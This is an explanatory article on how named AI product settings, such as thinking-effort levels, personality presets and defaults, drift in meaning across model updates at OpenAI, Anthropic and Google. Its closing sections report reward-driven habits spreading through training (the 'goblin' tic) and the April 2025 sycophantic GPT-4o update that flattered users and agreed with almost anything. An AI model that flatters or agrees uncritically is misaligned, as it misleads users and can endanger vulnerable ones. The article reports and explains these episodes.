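# Keeping the meaning of named behavior settings stable across model updates

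## What is a named behavior setting, and when does it keep its meaning?

A named behavior setting is an option in an AI product that a person picks by name, such as "Standard" or "Extended" thinking, "high" effort, a "Friendly" personality, or "concise" replies. What the setting does depends on software that the provider revises many times a year, so the behavior can change while the name stays the same. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, reduced the time its model spent thinking at the Standard level but kept the option's name. It had observed that users preferred faster responses, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

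Standard involved less thinking on January 11 than on January 9. The label's meaning changed if it stood for a certain amount of thinking, but not if it stood for OpenAI's current view of the best balance between speed and quality. OpenAI later described Standard in the second way, calling it a balance of speed and intelligence on a help page. Many people who pick an option by its name have probably never decided which of the two meanings they are relying on.

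### What sits behind a label

A language model turns input text into output text using its weights, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts in training. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many current models produce working text before they answer, which the user usually does not see in full. Providers call this text thinking or reasoning, and a reasoning-effort setting guides how much of it the model produces. Developers who build their own products on a model reach it through an API, which lets one program send requests to another.

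A model's behavior depends on its system prompt as well as its weights. The system prompt is a set of instructions about tone, format, tools and limits that the provider or developer can place before the user's first message. Changing these instructions changes how the model behaves without retraining it. On January 22, 2026, for example, OpenAI made ChatGPT's default personality more conversational and announced the change as a system prompt update.

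The default, the setting that applies when nobody chooses one, can matter a lot. For example, Google lets developers who use its Gemini models set a filter threshold for each category of harmful content. If a developer doesn't set one, the default applies, which is "Off" for Gemini 2.5 according to Google's *Safety settings*.

A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, often with a date in its name, that developers can request by its own identifier. According to OpenAI's developer reference page *GPT-6 Astra*, snapshots are meant to keep performance and behavior consistent. An alias is a model name that the provider can point to a newer version. Google offers both. The name gemini-3.5-flash refers to one specific model, while gemini-flash-latest moves to each new release, with two weeks' notice by email.

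A name's format doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Under the rules in *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic's guide to its Claude models, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot. OpenAI calls chat-latest a snapshot, but it is an alias in the sense used here because it points to whatever model ChatGPT's paying users currently get.

Anthropic holds the weights and configuration constant under each snapshot identifier, but it can still change the router that directs requests, the classifiers that screen for safety, and the logic that picks each next token. The company warns that such changes occasionally produce minor differences in behavior.

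### Kinds of setting

The most familiar settings control how deeply a model reasons. ChatGPT users now choose among levels such as Instant, Medium, High and Extra High, and developers use a similar scale in the API, from "none" or "low" up to "max", depending on the model. Other settings control style. ChatGPT has a menu for tone, warmth and use of emoji, and OpenAI's API has a verbosity parameter with the values low, medium and high.

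Other settings govern permissions and risk. Since June 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, users can choose when ChatGPT must ask before it uses a connected app: always, before making any change, or only before important changes. The last option depends on a judgment about what counts as important, and an update could change that judgment as easily as it could change a tone of voice, with worse results.

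A setting can fall into more than one of these groups. According to *Effort*, Anthropic's guide for developers, the effort setting affects every token of the response, including thinking and tool calls, which are requests a model makes to outside programs. Lower effort therefore brings fewer and terser tool calls. On Claude Fable 5.2, however, effort barely changes the length of the reply. A developer who chose "low" on another model partly to get shorter answers could lose that side effect by moving to Fable 5.2, even though the label is the same.

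Which updates can disturb a setting also depends on how the provider builds it. The simplest way is with prompt text. "Concise" may be just a sentence in the system prompt, and new weights can respond differently to the same sentence. For example, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* says that GPT-5.6 tends to write shorter replies by default than GPT-5.5 did, so an old instruction such as "Be concise" can now make replies too brief.

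A second way to build a named setting is to train the model to respond to a parameter. When a developer sends the word "medium" with a request, the word helps shape the model's input, and training determines how the model responds. Anthropic calls its effort parameter "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The company can recalibrate the signal with each new model. It did so for Claude Sonnet 5.5, where a given level does not produce the same amount of thinking as on Claude Sonnet 5.

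Sometimes the label selects a different model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, when GPT-6 is selected, the thinking levels from Instant to Extra High all run on GPT-6 Sol, but the next level, Pro, runs on GPT-6 Astra. The interface presents this change of model as if it were just another increase in thinking depth. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* warns business customers that the model behind "Instant" can change.

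In a content filter, a scoring system rates content for harm, and the named setting determines the score at which the filter blocks it. Gemini's BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH setting, for instance, blocks only content that scores high. The meaning of such a setting can change when the scoring changes, even if the threshold stays the same. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the filter uses both the probability and the severity of harm by default, but only the probability for models older than the Gemini 1.5 generation. BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH therefore applies a different rule to those older models than to newer ones.

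### Behavior as a distribution

A model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different occasions. The behavior of a label is therefore a spread of possible responses, some likelier than others. For a label L on model version v, it can be written as

P(response | prompt, v, L)

which reads: the probability of each possible response, given the prompt, the version and the label. The version has to include everything the provider can alter, so v covers the system prompt, the router and the filters as well as the weights. The default counts as one more value of L. Behavioral drift is then a change in P over time while the names stay the same.

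Nobody can compare whole distributions over every possible prompt, so people measure some feature of the responses, such as words, thinking tokens, seconds or the share of correct answers, and average it over a set of prompts. An average can hide large differences between calls. In *thinkingLevel*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user listed nine calls to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at the "low" thinking level, on tasks that the user described as equally complex. Seven of the calls used between 100 and 3,188 thinking tokens, and the other two used about 62,900 each. The median was about 2,000 tokens, but the mean was roughly 15,000, which was not close to any single call. A version of "low" that used 15,000 tokens on every call would have the same average but would be quite a different product for anyone paying by the token or waiting for a reply.

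A workable promise of stability allows P to change within limits, because requiring it to stay exactly the same would rule out nearly every update, including improvements. The promise specifies which features matter, which prompts to measure them on and how much change is acceptable. Semantic continuity, in this sense, means that a label keeps its meaning across updates within a stated tolerance. Testers can check this with an equivalence test, a statistical test that can support the claim that two versions differ by less than a set margin.

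### What a provider could hold fixed

That leaves open which features matter, and here the word "same" covers several different promises.

A provider could keep the mechanism behind a setting the same, whether that is the prompt text, the parameter value, the choice of model or the threshold. This is the easiest promise for a company to check, but users learn the least from it about what they will get. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 in ChatGPT, it moved people who had selected "Latest" to the new model, in its words, "at the same effort". The same effort value may still produce a different amount of thinking on GPT-6. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to preserve their current effort level where the new model supports it, while Anthropic tells them, for several of its recent models, to measure the levels again instead of reusing old settings.

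Keeping the absolute behavior would mean using the same number of words, tokens or seconds as before. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI don't promise this for thinking. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* describes its levels as "relative allowances" with no strict token guarantee, Anthropic's levels are signals, and OpenAI warns that thinking time is not directly comparable across models. They have reason not to promise it, because a newer model may need fewer tokens to reach the same answer, and a fixed amount of thinking would then waste the user's time and money. But some people need absolute behavior, for example when a reply has to fit in a box on a screen or arrive within two seconds.

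A setting's meaning could also be its effect relative to the default. The default effort is "high" for Claude Opus 5 and "medium" for Claude Opus 5.5. Setting "medium" therefore reduces effort below the default on the older model, but on the newer one, Anthropic notes, it has the same effect as omitting the parameter. A developer who chooses "medium" to save tokens relative to the default would no longer save any, even if "medium" produced the same number of tokens on both models.

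Preserving the order of the levels is a weaker requirement. Users can reasonably expect "high" to involve at least as much thinking as "medium", and "medium" at least as much as "low", on the same prompt. The prompt must be the same because, as OpenAI explains, its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks at any effort level. But the Gemini user also listed calls at "medium", and "low" used more thinking tokens than "medium" on five of the six prompts that matched by length. That is one user's handful of calls, and Google may well regard the result as a fault, but it shows that the order should be tested rather than assumed. A level's place in the scale can also change while the order stays the same. GPT-5.6 added a "max" level above "xhigh", so "xhigh" was no longer the top level, though the old levels kept their order.

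Finally, a provider could keep the setting fit for the purpose people chose it for. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 at medium effort as comparable to the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high. Someone who picked "high" on the old model because it was just good enough would now do about as well with "medium". For "high" to keep meaning "just good enough for this work", the new model should think less at that setting. This is the best argument for letting labels follow the best current behavior, and it also applies to Standard in January 2026. But users choose the same setting for different purposes. If one person chose Standard for its speed and another for its accuracy, a cut in thinking time that suits the first may fail the second. With style labels, the purpose itself can be unclear. OpenAI cautions developers that "friendly" is ambiguous and advises them to describe the writing choices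 they want instead.

### The example of "concise"

These promises lead to different results once the default changes. Suppose a model's default reply averages 300 words in version 1, and its "concise" reply averages 150. In version 2, the default grows to 400 words. The provider wants to tell users that "concise" is unchanged, so it has to decide how long a concise reply should now be.

| What stays fixed | Calculation | "Concise" in version 2 |
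|---|---|---|
| Absolute length | 150 | 150 words |
| Ratio to the default | 400 × (150 / 300) | 200 words |
| Difference from the default | 400 − (300 − 150) | 250 words |

All three answers are faithful to version 1, yet the longest is two thirds longer than the shortest. The remaining promises do not settle which length is right. Keeping the mechanism means leaving the instruction unchanged and accepting whatever length the new weights produce. Keeping the order permits any length under 400 words. Keeping fitness depends on why the default grew by 100 words. If the extra words are padding, 150 words is still right, but if they are facts a reader needs, a 150-word reply may leave out something important. "Concise is unchanged" is therefore ambiguous until the provider says which quantity it has kept.

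The ambiguity arises only because the default changed. Had it stayed at 300 words, all three rows of the table would give 150. The default can also get shorter, as it did with GPT-5.6. If it fell to 200 words, the same three rules would give 150, 100 and 50. If it fell to 140, keeping the difference would give an impossible length of minus 10 words, and keeping the absolute length would make "concise" replies longer than ordinary ones. A provider that had promised to keep both the length and the order of the settings fixed would then have to break one of those promises.

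The choice of prompts also matters. Suppose half of all questions are about cooking and half are about medicine, and the default reply to both was 300 words long. In version 2, only the medical replies grew, to 500 words, so the overall default is again 400. The provider can keep the ratio on average by making every concise reply 200 words long. Concise cooking answers would then be a third longer than before, although the default cooking answers had not changed, and concise medical answers would be 40 percent of the default length instead of half.

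## How have thinking-time and effort labels changed meaning?

A thinking level is harder to check than the word count of a "concise" answer, because it controls work that users mostly don't see. It also has no natural unit, so users can't tell from the label "medium" how much thinking to expect.

### How a developer sets an effort level

Up to a point, a model generally gives better answers when it produces more working text first, but users wait longer and subscribers use up their allowance faster. Developers call the computation a model uses while answering test-time compute, and they can plot answer quality against it. The effort levels are points on that curve, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which explains why the company's coding tool, Claude Code, had become worse for some users in spring 2026. Anthropic picks points that offer a good range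 of trade-offs between answer quality, waiting time and usage, then chooses one as the default for each product. The product sends that value to the model unless the user selects another.

Capability usually improves less with each increase in effort. Anthropic tells developers that Claude Fable 5.2 already shows most of its gain at "high", and that "max" often adds only a little more at a higher price. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* warns that higher effort can lead to overthinking and worse output when a task has conflicting instructions or no clear stopping point. Each level corresponds to an average amount of thinking, since a model at any one level still thinks longer about hard problems than about easy ones.

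These invented figures for a single model show the typical shape.

| Level | Thinking tokens per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 60% |
| Medium | 4,000 | 72% |
| High | 16,000 | 78% |
| Max | 64,000 | 80% |

Each level uses four times as much thinking as the one below it, but the gains shrink from 12 percentage points to 6 to 2. If High is the default, four kinds of change can alter what people get, and they affect different people.

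The provider can rename a setting, for example from High to "Extended", without changing the answers users get. It can also remap the label by connecting the word "High" to another model, which may change the answers for everyone who uses High.

Changing the default level affects only people who have never chosen one. If the default moves from High to Medium, the accuracy of the answers they get drops from 78 to 72 percent, and the model does a quarter as much thinking.

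A new model has its own curve, so the provider usually has to recalibrate the levels. Say the new model reaches 78 percent with 6,000 tokens. The provider could set High to 6,000 tokens, which keeps the accuracy and cuts the thinking by more than half, or leave it at 16,000 and let the accuracy rise. Either choice changes what High gives the people who deliberately picked it.

Finally, a level's meaning can change by mistake. Users can't tell from the answers alone whether a change is an error or a deliberate recalibration. The provider may also be unaware of the error, and so unable to announce it.

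### ChatGPT from September 2025 to February 2026

On September 17, 2025, OpenAI began letting paying ChatGPT users choose how long GPT-5 with Thinking spent on an answer. Some users had complained that answers took too long. Standard became the default, and the previous default on the Plus plan was now called Extended. Subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan also got Light, the fastest level, and Heavy, for deeper reasoning.

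This changed the default. Plus subscribers who did nothing got quicker answers with less thinking, and those who wanted the old amount had to choose Extended. OpenAI explained this in its release notes the same day, and ChatGPT remembered a user's choice for later questions. However, the control was at first available only on the website, and the choice did not carry over to the phone apps.

OpenAI then used the same labels for new models. It updated GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 in November, saying that the new Thinking model adapted its thinking time more precisely to complex tasks, and released GPT-5.2 on December 11. By the end of the year, someone who had picked Extended in September to keep GPT-5's old default was choosing a level for a model two updates newer.

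On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced the Standard thinking time within one model, GPT-5.2. The same update lowered Light and, by mistake, Extended. On February 3, OpenAI made another small reduction to Standard, based on testing. On February 4, it restored Extended to its earlier level.

OpenAI disclosed all of this in a single note on February 4. Its ChatGPT and model release notes have no entries for January 10 or February 3, although OpenAI used the ChatGPT notes in that period to announce better dictation and a more conversational default personality. People who relied on the release notes learned of the January reduction 25 days after it took effect, and of the February one a day after. By the definition used here, both were silent changes for those readers. OpenAI did not say when it discovered the mistake with Extended, so it may have been unaware of the mistake for part of that delay.

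The mistaken cut to Extended affected people who had deliberately asked for more thinking. Unlike the cut to Standard, it can't be explained as a new balance between speed and quality, and OpenAI itself treated it as something to correct. OpenAI didn't say how large any of these changes were, so users could not judge how much thinking they had lost.

In the same note, OpenAI warns that thinking time is not directly comparable across models and adds that it tunes each model independently. The warning is fair for a move from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but it does not apply to the January reduction, because the model was GPT-5.2 both before and after. A user who compared Standard in the first week of January with Standard in the third would have been right to conclude that the setting had changed.

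Users who suspected a change had little evidence beyond response times. In *GPT 5.2 Extended thinking webchat has unworkably slow token (4 tps) generation*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported that thinking time at the Heavy level had dropped from 30 minutes to between 10 and 15 on similar tasks. OpenAI did not list Heavy among the levels it had lowered. The user couldn't tell whether the model was reasoning less or running faster. The same post reported speeds of 4 tokens per second during a fault and 14 later on. Thirty minutes at 4 tokens per second produces 7,200 tokens, which would take less than nine minutes at 14 tokens per second. The change in speed could therefore explain the entire drop if those speeds applied to the tasks in question, which the post does not establish.

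The same confusion appeared in davidbarker's *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex are now 40% faster*, a Hacker News discussion from early February 2026 about a speed-up for API customers. One commenter suspected that OpenAI had just lowered the reasoning effort, and recalled that the quality of GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT fell a week or two after its release. Another commenter, tedsanders, writing as an OpenAI employee, replied that each token now took less time, that the model's weights were unchanged, and that OpenAI takes care to keep API behavior constant. Another user objected that tedsanders had answered about the API when the complaint was about ChatGPT.

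The objection was a good one, since a company can keep a model unchanged in its API and still lower the thinking level that its own app requests. OpenAI's note shows that it had lowered levels in ChatGPT. However, the January reduction came 30 days after GPT-5.2's release, not a week or two after, as the first commenter remembered.

### New words and new models in ChatGPT

On June 10, 2026, OpenAI replaced most of the labels in the menu for Plus and Pro users. It renamed Standard to Medium, Extended to High, and Heavy to Extra High, and removed Light. OpenAI published a table of the old and new names the same day, so the change was transparent, and users of the three renamed levels had no reason to expect different answers.

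Pro subscribers could still choose between Pro Standard and Pro Extended, but "Standard" now appeared only as a level of the Pro model. An old guide that recommended Standard for everyday questions would have confused Pro subscribers. Plus subscribers couldn't have followed it because the word was no longer in their menu.

"Instant" also changed meaning while keeping its name. In June, users could let Instant switch to Medium automatically when a question called for more reasoning. OpenAI retired this switching for Plus and Pro users on September 14, except where ChatGPT switches for safety purposes. After that, users who had left it on would get an Instant answer to a hard question unless they selected a higher level themselves. Those who missed OpenAI's announcement of the change would have seen the same label in the menu.

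When GPT-6 reached ChatGPT on October 7, even the wait before an answer became a poor guide to how much the model was thinking. GPT-6 can begin to answer while it continues to think or use tools, and then add further findings. Someone who judges the High setting by that wait may find it much faster than before, even if the model does just as much work. On October 16, OpenAI changed GPT-6 Pro again without renaming it, making responses faster and letting several agents work on parts of a task in parallel.

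In ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, users can also see presets called "Power", which combine a model with an effort level. On October 26 OpenAI noted that some Plus and Pro users might see GPT-6.1 Terra at Medium in the default Power presets instead of GPT-6.1 Sol at Light. The preset's name stays the same, and its effort label is higher but applies to a different model, so users can't tell from the labels whether the preset involves more thinking or less. Because the change reaches only some users, two people on the same plan can have different defaults. "Light" was still in use in Work more than four months after OpenAI had removed it from the chat menu.

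### Claude Code's default effort

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026, it set the default effort to high. The model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence with much less delay on most tasks, and avoided the occasional very long waits. Anthropic therefore made medium the default for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code on March 4, and explained why in a dialog in the program.

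Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices at startup and a more visible effort selector to show people they could return to high effort, but most stayed on medium. On April 7, after more complaints, the company reversed the decision, which it later called the wrong trade-off. Users had said they would rather start with higher intelligence and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

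"Medium" and "high" kept their meanings throughout these 34 days. Anthropic changed only the default and said so at the time, which was much better than what ChatGPT users got in January, but users still complained. It is also unclear why the majority kept medium. Some may have preferred the shorter waits, and others may have dismissed the dialog without reading it. Anthropic's account includes no figures that would distinguish the two groups.

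The complaints can't all be attributed to the medium effort default, because Anthropic traced them to three separate changes, of which that was only one. Another was an instruction to write shorter replies, added in April after the default had gone back to high. The third was a bug that began on March 26 and overlapped with the medium default for twelve days. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it took each step. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, to make resuming it cheaper, but the bug cleared it again on every remaining turn of the session.

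In those sessions, the model kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. Even users who had selected high effort could lose most of the model's earlier thinking. As with the Extended mistake, the setting on the screen stayed the same while the user lost some of its benefit, but here the fault was in how the reasoning was handled, not in the level. The code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. It fixed the bug on April 10.

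None of the three changes affected Anthropic's API. By late April, Claude Code defaulted to "xhigh" effort for the newer Opus 4.7 and "high" for every other model, while the API defaulted to "high" for Opus 4.7. The default effort therefore depended on the product as well as the model.

### One scale across many Claude models

Anthropic uses the same five effort labels, from "low" to "max", for nearly all its recent models, but their effects differ between models. The default also changed, from high on Claude Opus 5 to medium on Opus 5.5. This doesn't necessarily mean less thinking, because the two models may think for different lengths of time at medium. A developer who had set "high" in the request would stay at high, but the effect of that setting might still differ.

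Anthropic recalibrated the effort levels for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but kept their names and the default, which is high, as it was on Sonnet 5. Anthropic does not say whether the model thinks more or less at each level than before. It tells developers to run a new "effort sweep", which means testing their own tasks at each level.

Models can also differ in how closely they follow the setting. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.7 follows effort levels more strictly than Opus 4.6 did, especially at low and medium, where it does what the user asked for without doing extra work. A developer who was happy with low effort on Opus 4.6 may have been unknowingly relying on that extra work, and would find the newer model's answers shallow on complex problems. Anthropic advises raising the effort in that case.

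Effort has little to do with the length of the visible reply on Fable 5.2, and Anthropic warns that changing it does not reliably shorten responses on Opus 5 either. For both models, Anthropic recommends using the prompt to control length.

The recommended level for a given kind of work has also changed. For coding, Anthropic advised developers to start at xhigh on Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but at high on Opus 5, with xhigh for demanding work. This change is consistent with each generation performing better at the same level. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5's lower settings often outperform xhigh on earlier models. A team that kept xhigh out of habit would probably still get good results, but might pay for thinking it no longer needed.

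People who use the Claude app see less of this. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* says that each model has its own recommended level, marked "Default" in the menu. It also describes the levels once for all models and calls high the best overall balance of quality and speed. That description doesn't fit Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 well, because Anthropic's developer guide makes medium the default for both and recommends it as the starting point for most work on Haiku. The "Default" mark is probably the better guide, since it at least varies with the model.

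### What OpenAI tells developers to do

Developers who use OpenAI's API have received different advice with each of the last three model families.

| New model | Where OpenAI suggests starting | What else it suggests trying |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Medium, as a balanced starting point | Low for speed; high or xhigh only for a measured gain |
| GPT-5.6 | The level in use on GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 | One level lower |
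| GPT-6 | The current level, where the new model supports it | Low, where the new model lacks the old level |

OpenAI was most cautious with GPT-5.5, telling developers to treat it as a new model family to tune for and not as a drop-in replacement for GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. It listed the medium default among the model's behavioral changes, and said that GPT-5.5 reached strong results with fewer reasoning tokens than earlier models at the same effort. The same label therefore now stood for less thinking. OpenAI presented this as an improvement in efficiency, and for a developer who cares about results and cost it may well be one. In the same guide, OpenAI noted a similar shift in the verbosity setting, with low giving proportionally shorter replies on GPT-5.5 than on GPT-5.4.

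For GPT-5.6, OpenAI suggested keeping the current effort level as a baseline and comparing it with the next level down, because the new model could often match or exceed the previous model's quality with fewer tokens. This advice shows that OpenAI did not expect the same label to produce the same quality on both models.

OpenAI's guidance for GPT-6 is to keep the "current effective reasoning effort". If a developer never set the parameter, the effective level is the old model's default, which the developer has to look up. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra achieved stronger results in several evaluations with substantially fewer output tokens, so a developer who follows the advice should not expect the old token counts.

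Some levels cannot carry over. GPT-6 Astra does not support "none", which turns reasoning off, and OpenAI recommends low in its place. GPT-6 Sol supports "none", but its successor in the same family, GPT-6.1 Sol, does not. A developer who used "none" to get the fastest possible reply would have to accept some reasoning on GPT-6.1 Sol or use a different model. Recalibration is harder to notice than a missing level because the old request still works.

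Anthropic asks developers to run fresh tests, which is more work than following OpenAI's latest advice but safer where the effort level matters. OpenAI's approach gives a quick starting point to the many teams that would otherwise do no testing. The two approaches are more similar than they seem, since OpenAI also tells developers moving from "minimal" to compare results on representative tasks, starting at "low".

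### Measurements at the same level

To measure how much a level has changed, one would run the same prompts on both versions with the level set explicitly, then count the thinking tokens and score the answers. The companies' own comparisons mostly lack these numbers. Anthropic's statement that Sonnet 5 at medium is comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high includes no score or token count, and OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.5 gives only the direction of the change. The Gemini user's nine calls include token counts, but they compare levels within a single model, so they don't show how a level changed between versions.

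micjm's *OpenAI may be in cost control mode*, a blog post of November 26, 2026, provides some outside evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It draws on a system in which models compete on real work and receive Elo ratings based on wins and losses. For each model, micjm compared the reasoning tokens it used with those its opponents used in the same contests. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used fairly normal amounts, but their 6.2 successors were outliers that reasoned much less than their opponents. Their output tokens per task also fell.

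Comparing models within the same contest guards against mistaking a run of easy tasks for a cut in thinking. But the post does not state the effort level, so the drop could reflect recalibrated levels, a lower default or different settings chosen by the people running the contests. The explanation in the post's title is also only one possibility, since token counts would fall whether the company was trying to save money or had made its model more efficient. Repeating the contests with the same explicit level on each version would show whether the label had come to stand for less thinking, and comparing the scores would show whether users had lost anything as a result.

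## How have style and personality labels changed meaning?

Unlike a thinking level, a style setting visibly affects every reply. Someone who has chosen ChatGPT's "Friendly" personality may well notice if the replies become less warm. The cause is harder to identify, because OpenAI could have rewritten the preset, replaced the model or changed how the model writes by default.

### How a style preset works

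A style preset is mostly text that the provider adds to the system prompt when a user selects the preset. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), an account of an odd verbal habit in its models, includes part of the text for Nerdy, a former ChatGPT preset. In that text, OpenAI told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to tackle weighty subjects without taking itself too seriously.

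The published part contains no quantities, so how playful a reply is depends on how the current model interprets "playful" and how it writes when nobody asks for a style. The Nerdy preset also relied on training, not just prompt text. OpenAI used a score that favored the Nerdy style during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that makes high-scoring replies more likely.

According to OpenAI's help page, a user's saved memories and custom instructions can weaken or override a preset personality. OpenAI also limits what a personality covers. If someone with Friendly selected asks for an email draft or code, ChatGPT should follow the request and its context instead of the chatty style.

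ChatGPT also has finer controls that work alongside the chosen personality preset, according to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*. *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (Komando, 2026) lists controls for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji, each of which can be set to More, Default or Less. These labels are relative, so their meaning depends on a default that OpenAI revises. Komando notes that "Less" emoji means fewer, not zero. A user who wants no emoji in work messages might pick "Less", but the label doesn't specify an absolute amount.

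### From Robot and Listener to Efficient and Friendly

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's first four personalities, Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, with GPT-5 in August 2025. With GPT-5.1 on November 12, it renamed Robot to Efficient and Listener to Friendly, and updated how both behaved. It also added Professional, Candid and Quirky. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) lists Friendly and Efficient among the additions, so some readers may not have realized they had replaced older presets.

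techyes' *Openai chatgpt gpt 5 update biggest changes* reproduces OpenAI's original descriptions of the style and personality labels, which can be compared with the help page as it stood in September 2026.

| Original name | Later name | Kept in the description | Changed in the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Efficient | Direct answers "without extra words" | "Precise" and "emotionless" gave way to "concise and plain" |
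| Listener | Friendly | Warmth, "calm clarity and light wit" | "Laid-back" became "chatty" |
| Cynic | Cynical | Everything | Nothing but punctuation |

Someone who had chosen Listener for its restraint had reason to try Friendly again before relying on it, because "chatty" suggests a less restrained style. The new name at least signaled that the behavior might have changed. Users of the Cynical preset had no such signal, because its description stayed the same while OpenAI replaced the model behind it several times, from GPT-5 to GPT-6. A stable description shows that OpenAI's stated intention hasn't changed, but the preset's jokes may still have become sharper or milder.

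The menu now offers Default and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Komando found the same list on October 20, 2026, and OpenAI announced no changes in its ChatGPT release notes for October and November. Nerdy is the only personality that OpenAI has removed without a successor.

OpenAI's own examples suggest that a model's habits can show strongly through a preset. The help page describes Professional as polished and formal and recommends it for workplace communication. Yet the sample Professional answer to a question about a rainy day opens with "Curl up mode is absolutely allowed here", and another sample includes a joke about "a furry little Serena Williams". OpenAI doesn't say which model wrote these samples. If they are typical, someone who chose Professional for its formality would sometimes get much the same banter as everyone else.

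### How Nerdy changed the other settings

The Nerdy preset affected people who had never selected it. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increases did not seem alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI noticed an even bigger increase and looked for the source.

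The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as under all the other settings combined. OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained creature words such as "goblin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the score meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the outputs with creature words, so OpenAI had been unknowingly rewarding those words.

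The training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. OpenAI's explanation is that developers reuse some of a model's replies as examples in later training, so the model learns any tic in those replies as part of its ordinary writing.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy option but mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. The habit may have spread to other presets too. In OpenAI's sample Friendly reply about teaching a raccoon to play tennis, the animal is a "fuzzy chaos gremlin", though a single example can't show where the phrase came from.

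Goblins are harmless, but flattery or false confidence could spread in the same way. A provider that checks only the preset it has just retrained could miss a change in the others. Users of a retired preset may also not know what replaced it. In its account, OpenAI does not say which style Nerdy users got afterward, and its *Model Release Notes* for March do not mention the retirement.

### A default that keeps moving

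Every preset departs from how the model writes by default, and OpenAI adjusts that default often. The changes below are to Instant, the fast model that most people use in ChatGPT. OpenAI announced most of them in its release notes, but it described GPT-5.1 in a launch post and the first GPT-5.5 version in *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026). Gangwar (2026) reported the latest change in *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to*.

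| Date | Model | Change in tone or length |
|---|---|---|
| November 12, 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Warmer and more conversational |
| January 22, 2026 | GPT-5.2 | More conversational, through a new system prompt |
| February 10 | GPT-5.2 | More measured and grounded |
| March 3 | GPT-5.3 | Fewer caveats and overly declarative phrases |
| March 16 | GPT-5.3 | Fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" |
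| May 5 | GPT-5.5 | More concise, with a more natural tone |
| May 28 | GPT-5.5 | Fewer overly long or bullet-heavy replies |
| Late June | GPT-5.5 | "More fun to talk to" |

These eight changes took place in less than eight months. OpenAI made the default more conversational in January and more measured 19 days later. It announced all of these changes, but it described them in adjectives and did not say how they would affect the presets. In the January note, it only reminded users that they could still pick another style.

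When the default becomes warmer, Friendly has the same problem as "concise" does when the default becomes longer. Friendly can stay as warm as before and differ less from the default, or it can become warmer by the same amount, which some of its users may find cloying. OpenAI has not said whether it tries to preserve Friendly's level of warmth or its difference from the default.

An instruction can stay in effect after the problem it was meant to solve is gone, as a recent episode with ChatGPT shows. *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that some users complained in September 2026 that ChatGPT began nearly every reply with their name. After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, others reported the opposite. One found that ChatGPT knew their name but had not used it in six different conversations. Justin Bleuel of OpenAI explained that the company had asked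 the previous model to use names less often and had overcorrected. By December 8, OpenAI was rolling out a fix.

Bleuel's explanation suggests that an instruction for one model affected its successor too strongly, although OpenAI has not said whether the wording stayed the same. The preset descriptions had not changed, but a user who had chosen Friendly for its personal touch could reasonably have felt that it had become less friendly.

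### The flattering default of April 2025

The most serious change to the default happened before ChatGPT had a personality menu. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI announced improvements to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It first listed better decisions about when to save memories and stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, but users noticed that the model praised them extravagantly and agreed with almost anything. Researchers call this sycophancy, and OpenAI withdrew the update because of it on April 29. The Independent reported that OpenAI accepted that the flattering tone could be dangerous for some users.

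In a follow-up post about what it had missed, OpenAI explained that it had combined several changes that each looked useful, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

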